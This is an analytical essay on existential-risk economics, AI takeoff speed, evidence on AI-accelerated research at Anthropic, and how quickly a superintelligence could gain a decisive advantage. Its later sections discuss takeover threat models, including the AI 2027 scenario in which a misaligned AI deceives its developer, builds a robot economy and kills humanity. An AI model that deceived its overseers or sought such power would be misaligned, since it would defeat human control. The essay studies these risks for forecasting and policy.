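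Societies may give up some growth in consumption for safety, though few would give up all of it. As people become richer, additional consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a poor society accepts dangerous technologies for their benefits and a rich one spends heavily on safety, so the hazard rises and later falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the change as a "pivot to safety". Faster growth can raise the annual risk and still improve the odds of survival, because society reaches the pivot sooner.

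### The assumptions behind the growth model

The result assumes that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. The hazard at time t is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2), where the first factor represents dangerous technology and the second represents protection. With k = 0.5, the chance of lasting survival is about 14%. If dangerous technology grows faster, with k = 1.5, and protection improves only as fast as before, the chance is zero. Faster AI development with unchanged progress on alignment would be much closer to this case than to a general acceleration.

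The model also assumes that somebody chooses policy rationally for society as a whole. But safety from extinction is a global public good. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions and receives only part of the benefit, so countries tend to spend too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme enough policy failures could make acceleration dangerous.

Nobody has measured the constants either. *Existential Risk and Growth* developed from an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner alone. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique on the EA Forum, objects that humanity's fate in that earlier version depends on two constants with little empirical evidence behind them. Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy greatly increased the danger and the returns to research diminished rapidly. The newer model uses a simpler equation, but the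 condition that β exceeds α is also an assumption.

Another problem arises if making new discoveries is dangerous, as well as living with old ones. If every risky experiment has a fixed chance of destroying the world, running the same experiments sooner would leave the total risk unchanged, while never running them would lower it. If running many at once makes each more dangerous, going faster raises the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) nevertheless conclude in a later version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

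2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, treats that paper as refuting technological pauses. This goes too far, because a finding about technological growth in general does not settle how fast to develop one especially dangerous technology. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of existing AI models from the danger of each new advance. Slowing development adds months of exposure to existing models and leaves the danger of each advance unchanged. A pause stops the danger from new advances while it lasts, but existing models remain dangerous. Neither effect includes what safety researchers might achieve in the extra time, which is usually the main reason for wanting a pause.

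A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises a different objection, that stagnation may be safer than crossing the peak if today's risk is low and the peak is very high. The answer depends on the time horizon. For example, the present hazard might be 0.01% a year, and crossing the peak might mean a 20% chance of catastrophe followed by complete safety. Stagnation would then give better odds of surviving to any date in the next 2,200 years, but worse odds after that. Stagnation guarantees catastrophe only in the very long run, which may matter little to somebody choosing a policy for this century.

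### Thorstad's challenge

David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe existential risk is high have a weaker case for reducing it than they suppose. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let q be a constant risk of extinction per century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + … = v(1 − q)/q.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. Cutting the risk to 10% in every future century raises this only to 9v, because dangers would continue and one would probably destroy humanity within about a thousand years. At 0.1% per century, the future would be worth 999v. The constant yearly hazards of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% used earlier make the future worth roughly 0.6v, 9.5v and 99v.

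Halving the risk in this century alone is worth 0.5v, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Thorstad shows that adding growth in value doesn't help the pessimist much, because growth raises the value of cutting risk far more when the risk is low. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 49,950v when the normal risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%.

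The case for reducing risk is much stronger if a short dangerous period leads to lasting safety. The next table gives Thorstad's calculations of the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
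| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Anyone who thinks that present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must expect the danger to pass quickly and later risk to be very low. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad criticises longtermists for counting cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period, two measures that are easy to confuse over long stretches of time. For a 50% chance of lasting another million centuries, humanity would have to keep its average risk to about one in 1.4 million per century.

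Thorstad also disputed Aschenbrenner's original growth model because it made consumption the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model, technology can raise the hazard directly, which largely answers that objection. His doubts about wise policy remain, as does his observation that safety technology can be dangerous. For example, equipment for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it.

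A catastrophe would kill billions of people now alive, and Thorstad accepts that some precautions may be worth taking for their sake alone. But his argument undermines the use of an enormous future to justify almost any sacrifice today, unless somebody can explain why the hazard will fall so low.

### What could bring the hazard down

Better institutions might reduce the risk, but Thorstad doubts that they could reduce it enough. A country with 5% of the world's people already has a reason to protect that 5%, so uniting all countries under one government would make existential safety at most twenty times as important to that government. He thinks risk must fall by a far larger factor. But the comparison is weak, because risk need not fall in proportion to how much governments care about safety. In the "safe first strike" scenario, each government may badly want to avoid war and still attack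 out of fear. An authority that could verify disarmament might remove most of the danger without anybody caring more about the future.

Biosecurity has a clearer target. Bostrom suggests screening people who work in certain laboratories and restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. But on Ord's figures, even perfect protection against engineered pandemics would only lower the non-AI risk from 7.4% to about 4.2% per century. In Thorstad's simple model, that reduction raises the value of the future from 12.5v to about 23v.

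Space settlement would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, since a natural disaster would be very unlikely to strike two planets at once. It would do much less against the human-made dangers that dominate most estimates. A pathogen could travel on a spacecraft, and a superintelligence able to control the Earth could probably take over a Martian colony too. The distances between stars might eventually isolate settlements, but not for many millennia. Some writers fear that expansion would cause new wars. Settlement would matter more once people had eliminated most human-made risk. If the natural extinction rate were 1 in 870,000 a year, the strictest of the bounds from the survival record, natural dangers alone would limit the future's value to about 8,700v.

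Aligned superintelligence is the most plausible cause of a large and rapid fall in risk, because it could work on all these dangers at once. It might invent defences faster than attackers could invent weapons. If it helped civilisation discover nearly every technology that physics allows, few black balls would remain undiscovered. Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity capable of managing existential risk.

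Alignment alone would not lower the hazard. Widespread access could put an aligned AI in the hands of the few people who would use it to destroy civilisation, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", and rival governments could use theirs to prepare for war. The hazard would fall only if defences proved stronger than attacks, or if somebody used AI to impose the policing and global authority that Bostrom describes. Imposing these could replace a risk of extinction with a permanent dictatorship. Nobody has shown that aligned AI would push the hazard almost to zero and keep it there.

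If aligned AI only reduced the background hazard somewhat, humanity would lose less by waiting for it. In the earlier example, aligned AI would remove a background hazard of 1% a year entirely, so a delay from 2026 to 2040 was worthwhile only if safety work cut the transition risk from 20% to below 8%. If aligned AI would only halve the hazard, the avoidable risk from waiting is 0.5% a year, and the delay is worthwhile if the transition risk falls below about 14%.

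## How fast AI could become far more capable than people

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. Some forecasters expect it to last about a year or less. Others think that shortages of computing power, data or time for experiments would make it much longer. The length of takeoff is a separate question from when it starts and from how quickly a finished superintelligence could change the physical world. For example, a takeoff could begin in 2027 and still last twenty years.

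### The feedback loop

Companies improve AI by buying more chips and by improving software, which includes algorithms, training data and the code that runs experiments. Chips and data centres take years to build, but a company can use better software almost immediately. Most models of a fast takeoff therefore assume a fixed supply of chips and estimate how much AI could improve through software alone.

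The loop starts when AI systems take over some of the research. They produce better software, which lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. These researchers then find the next improvements sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the AI researchers increase in number or ability fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

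Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computing power could run AI equivalent to 20 million researchers. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and models in one test used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI as good as the best human researchers would take no more computing power to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

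A simple equation shows when the loop accelerates. Let S be the quality of the software and E the research effort. Then

dS/dt = c × S^(1−b) × E^a,

where c is a constant, a measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective workforce, so E grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a−b).

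Growth speeds up if a is greater than b, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if a is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^−(a−b) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| a − b | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | About 56 months | 7.5 months |
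| 0 | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.1 | About 30 months | 2.1 months |
| 0.5 | About 13 months | 5 days |

In the bottom row, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in less than 14 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop working at some point before then.

Chan and colleagues take their values for a and b from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. The central estimates of a/b range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months, and progress that takes a year today would then take about five weeks.

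These estimates are very uncertain. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Computing power was growing rapidly during the period of past progress, and some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on that growth. If so, a/b would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise a/b.

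### Limits on computing, time and data

Automated AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other development. If the number of automated researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

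How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion (years of progress in months or less) if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might help them do it better.

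Some algorithms also need a lot of computing power to be useful. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as the available chips can exploit them. In that case, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more chips.

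Training takes time too, and a large run can last three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord argues that economic models omit the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, and that they make runaway growth look easier to achieve than it is. If each doubling in the table's fastest case required a new three-month training run, ten doublings would take 31 months, not 13. Companies might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how far either approach could go.

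Another possibility is that AI speeds up its own development only for a while. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. People would still have to find the harder improvements, and AI would speed up its own development less as the easy ones ran out.

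A shortage of data could limit AI progress in some fields and hardly matter in others. In mathematics and programming, models can attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results. AI could therefore speed up AI research long before it surpasses people at almost everything, and takeoff as defined here requires both.

### Whether AI research is already speeding up

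AI already does much of the work at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its research AI completes by itself under broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the index's level is less reliable than an outside count would be.

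The index doesn't measure speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if automation let the company try far more ideas, or almost zero if people still had to check everything.

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with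 much uncertainty. They were confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute.

Anthropic's own earlier estimates were somewhat lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi says the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, without claiming a doubling. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace, so the case for acceleration depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test.

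METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this figure is uncertain. It is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to score, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

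In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, research may not speed up as much, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish.

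METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking a finding that matters more for the length of takeoff than the doubling does. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much".

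### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company can make faster progress because AI helps its researchers, while still depending on a growing supply of people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that would keep speeding up even if those inputs stopped growing. In their model this happens when

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

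The first term corresponds to a/b in the earlier equation. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been tripling roughly every year. They set the last term at 6.5 because a 2.7-fold increase in computing power raises capability by about 6.5 points on the Epoch index, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

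The best available figure is lower, at 9% a point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. As of early 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and the company's models had gained 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower still, because people tend to overrate their own gains and labour is only part of research.

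This calculation is sensitive to the return to research. If the return were 1.4, close to Chan and colleagues' average, the threshold would fall to 11%. At 1.9, the highest of their central estimates, it would be about 8%, and the engineers' figure would already exceed it. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as a research input and Chan and colleagues count only labour. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points have probably raised productivity by more than the early ones. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

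METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled leaves open whether AI progress has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a feedback loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without self-amplification. AI may have given researchers a one-off boost, as a better set of tools would, and the pace would then stay at about double. It would keep rising if each generation of AI is strengthening the next by more than the last one did. A single year of faster progress looks much the same in both cases, particularly when the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

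The companies could release figures that would help tell these apart. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on running AI for its own research, rather than on experiments and salaries. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved little, millions of AI researchers would soon be short of chips.

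### Forecasts of the length of takeoff

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, estimates how much progress better software could produce after AI had fully automated AI research. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These estimates measure years of progress at the recent pace, when growth in chips and better software together raised the effective computing power behind AI about tenfold a year.

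Forethought ran a model like the one above many times, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. Forethought assumed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reached its limits. The top of that range is especially speculative, since it rests on interviews about how far software could surpass the human brain's efficiency.

Three years of progress at a tenfold annual rate is a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings. In the fastest case in the table, the first doubling takes four months and all ten take about 13 months. To fit all ten into a year, the first would need to take around 3.6 months. Ten years of progress would need about 33 doublings, and the same equation implies that the extra 23 would take less than two weeks, which is hard to believe. Whether an explosion produced three years of progress or ten would therefore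 depend mostly on physical limits and delays, and there is very little evidence about these.

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would then rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. No superhuman AI researcher existed when they published on 10 November 2026, so these forecasts imply a substantial chance that AI would get from the first milestone to the second in under 14 months. Superintelligence, which would have to be far better than the experts, might take longer.

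They extended the trend in Anthropic's automation levels, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in late 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff reported put it in mid-2028. They also reran their main model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, a figure based on their reading of METR's findings. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. The forecasts moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May.

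Selecting simulations in this way makes the result depend heavily on one uncertain measurement. Before the report, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The surprise could mean that takeoff is closer than the group thought, but it could also mean that the model was wrong in ways that make its later predictions unreliable. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It acknowledges possible errors but doubts that any would overturn the main conclusions.

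Other forecasters were more cautious before this evidence appeared. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. But experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress before, in the tournament on existential risk.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the fast forecasts extrapolate from the wrong data. He objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google which suggest that AI can reliably complete only much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the fast forecasts had predicted.

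Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's. AI could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tests while its usefulness in real research grows more slowly. The length of takeoff depends more on real research, since only useful discoveries improve the next model. Naam's figures weaken forecasts that rely on benchmarks, but they cover only a few months and don't rule out a sudden acceleration if AI learned to do the parts of research that still hold it back.

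## How fast a highly capable AI could change the world irreversibly

Even after a short takeoff, a superintelligence would need time to change anything outside its data centre. Estimates of how much time range from days to decades, partly because people disagree about science and industry and partly because they are estimating the time to different events.

### Four events with separate timetables

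- An actor, human or AI, gains a decisive strategic advantage when it is superior enough to control the world's future against all opposition.
- Recovery becomes impossible when people can no longer regain control or rebuild, even if most of them are still alive.
- Extinction happens when everyone is dead.
- Large benefits arrive when AI has, for example, cured most diseases or ended poverty.

A government with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it. Even if nobody held such an advantage, thousands of competing companies could make recovery impossible by coming to depend on AI systems that none of them could switch off without serious losses. A pandemic could cause extinction without anyone taking control first.

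People often apply arguments about one of these events to another. Slow clinical trials would delay cures, but they are poor evidence that a takeover would be slow, because a hostile AI would not seek regulatory approval. Similarly, the difficulty of killing every person doesn't show that people could keep control of the world.

### The fast view

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the case for very rapid action in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and he and Nate Soares argued for the same conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The part of the argument that concerns speed has four premises:

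1. AI will not stop at human ability or learn at human speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself.
2. A system much more intelligent than people could learn from much less evidence than they need.
3. With even a moderate connection to the outside world, such a system could gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure.
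4. People would get no second attempt. They can learn from the failures of weak systems, but the first serious failure of a strong enough one would kill them.

The first premise is mostly a claim about takeoff. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives a strong version, in which AI that can do science would probably far outperform humans immediately or very soon afterwards. The second premise matters most for how quickly the AI could then act. If thought can replace most physical experiments, an AI could design new technology in days and expect it to work. Otherwise, it has to wait for experimental results, as human researchers do.

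Yudkowsky supports the second premise with a point from information theory. Each bit of unpredictable information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no experiments could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). Human scientists need far more experiments, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. But real results are noisy, and the limit doesn't account for how long each experiment takes. Twenty month-long experiments that each depended on the one before would still take 20 months.

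AlphaZero is weak evidence of how fast an AI could change the world, because the rules of Go are completely known and a computer can simulate millions of games exactly. Nobody has an equally exact simulation of a living cell or a factory. AlphaFold is better evidence. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and says he has heard this objection less often since AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Its success suggests that an intelligent system can learn much more from existing data than experts expected. It doesn't show what such a system could do where nobody has collected the data.

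In his argument about alignment, Yudkowsky says that developers could not sustain a million failed attempts at a difficult piece of engineering, and that people would notice repeated failures at anything drastic. A hostile AI would face the same problem. To act as fast as he fears, it would have to get unfamiliar technology working on almost the first try, because each visible failure would warn people.

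He imagines that a conflict with such a system could end with everyone on Earth dying in the same second, though the preparations could have taken a week or several years.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days. He rejects it even for an AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies.

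He lists five things that would limit it. Physical processes take time, such as growing cells and building hardware. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so more intelligence would not let anyone predict them much further ahead. People impose laws and resist changing their habits. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits, for example on the speed of travel and the energy that computation requires.

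A simple formula shows how the first limit works. Suppose a project needs n experiments one after another, each lasting d months, plus W months of thinking at human speed. If AI thinks k times as fast, the project takes

T = n × d + W / k.

Take a ten-year project with 20 experiments of two months each and 80 months of thinking.

| Speed of thought | Experiments in sequence | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
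| Human | 20 | 120 months |
| 100 times human | 20 | 40.8 months |
| 1,000 times human | 20 | 40.1 months |
| 100 times human | 10 | 20.8 months |
| 100 times human | 2 | 4.8 months |

Thinking faster soon stops helping, but reducing the number of experiments needed, n, continues to help a great deal. Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree mainly about how far n can fall. Yudkowsky expects it to become very small, while Amodei expects some minimum to remain because logic alone can't establish certain facts.

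Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or patience. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria by the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

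He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although the average speed-up would be at least a hundredfold in both cases. He doubts that the first results could arrive so soon, because each project would have to wait for its own experiments, even if a vast number of projects ran in parallel.

His estimate is about benefits, and it is a poor guide to how fast an AI could take over. One of his five limits, the constraint from laws and from people's willingness to change, only holds back an AI that respects it. He says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and leaves unaligned AI for discussions of risk. Medicine is also an unusually slow field. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, which he considers fast by normal standards but far slower than the two months it arguably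 should have taken. A drug against ageing could take much longer to test, because ageing happens over decades. An AI seeking power could choose activities that do not require biological experiments or clinical trials.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raises a different objection to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei seems to assume that powerful AI will remain only a bit more intelligent than the best humans for 5 to 10 years after it arrives. If it kept improving, it might find ways around his limits. Amodei does expect AI to build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He also accepts that some limits will loosen with time. For example, better experiments on cells could replace many experiments on live animals. His 5 to 10 years is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for biology, but it depends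 on a judgement about returns to intelligence that nobody has tested above the human level.

### How quickly robots and factories could multiply

An AI that relies on people to run its power stations and chip factories has a reason to keep those people alive, and they have some means of stopping it. How quickly machines could replace human labour therefore affects both when recovery becomes impossible and when extinction could follow.

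Very few capable robots exist today. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It then considers a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work and demand soars at the end of 2027. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though Western companies could convert existing car plants in six to ten months. Precision gears would also run short, since current output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

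Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. A robot that never stopped would work about four times as many hours as a person in a normal week, so ten million of them could do the work of some 40 million people, or about 2% of all physical workers if there are two billion. But Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. Production can grow quickly even without such robots. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 a year during it.

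Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes robots that build robots. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested nearly everything it made. With the production methods of 2017, output would double roughly every year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time somewhat, but it would stay well under two years. Reinvesting only half of output would make it 20 months. He assumes no new technology, so growth accelerates only because the economy can manufacture its own workers.

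These rates apply only once the automated economy exists. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in the next two. So even in his explosive scenario, people would still do much of the essential work for several years, unless the AI finds much faster methods of production.

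Researchers at Forethought, which published *The Industrial Explosion* in 2025, have considered how quickly AI could expand industry. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, describes three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without people, and finally manufacturers can place individual atoms precisely. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for industry doubling in as little as a week, and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it. The first phase matters for takeover because an AI that controlled an economy through human employees might become very hard to remove even before it had many robots.

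The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the EA Forum thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the tables show what factories could produce if their owners reinvested nearly everything and governments let them, but not whether that would happen.

The takeover scenario *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) fits the same range. In it, a misaligned AI keeps its developer's trust in late 2027, expands a robot economy with human cooperation, and kills humanity in 2030, well after people have lost any realistic chance of stopping it. The scenario shows that these events could fit together in under three years, but it is not independent evidence that they would.

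### When a lead becomes decisive

If an actor's output doubles every D years and it starts L years before an otherwise equal rival, it will have 2^(L/D) times the rival's output. In Binder's example, a two-year head start with yearly doubling gives four times the rival's production. If output doubled every two years, which he thinks more likely in an economy that gave up fossil fuels, the same head start would give only twice the rival's production. With weekly doubling, a three-month head start would give about 8,000 times as much.

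If a country with a quarter of world output quadrupled its production while the rest of the world's stayed the same, it would produce 57% of the total, more than all other countries combined. Military power depends heavily on industry, and Binder notes that a state with few people could field a huge automated arsenal.

Still, an AI could produce more than everyone else without being able to control them. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the world's largest economy and its only nuclear weapons, but it could not dictate what the Soviet Union did. Today a much poorer country with nuclear weapons could threaten to retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would require a way to overcome that threat, or enough influence over rival governments to keep them from making it. On the fast view, new technology might provide this almost at once. If the advantage has to come from factories, it would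 probably take several years, and rivals would see much of the buildup.

A leader could also lose its advantage by waiting. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The first actor might therefore feel pressure to act before its advantage is secure.

### The slow view

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world much more gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies despite their enormous effects. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says the transformation will unfold "over decades".

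Their reasoning separates three stages, which a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates with law firms. Producing a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms in general to use that tool is diffusion. Most progress in generative AI so far has been invention, with a little innovation. On this view, even a dramatic invention would move through the later stages only as fast as the organisations adopting it.

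This is a good argument about benefits, because a cure helps nobody until doctors prescribe it, and a company may take years to reorganise itself around a new tool. Binder thinks the delay would be shorter, because AI workers could fit into existing jobs and so would spread more like an influx of skilled labourers than like cars or trains. He notes that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. If one country refused to automate, another would grow rich by automating. Even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

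Binder also calls the few years that adoption might take "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Those years may matter little for predicting when the world will change. But once such AI exists, a few years of slow adoption could be most of the time people have to notice and correct a problem.

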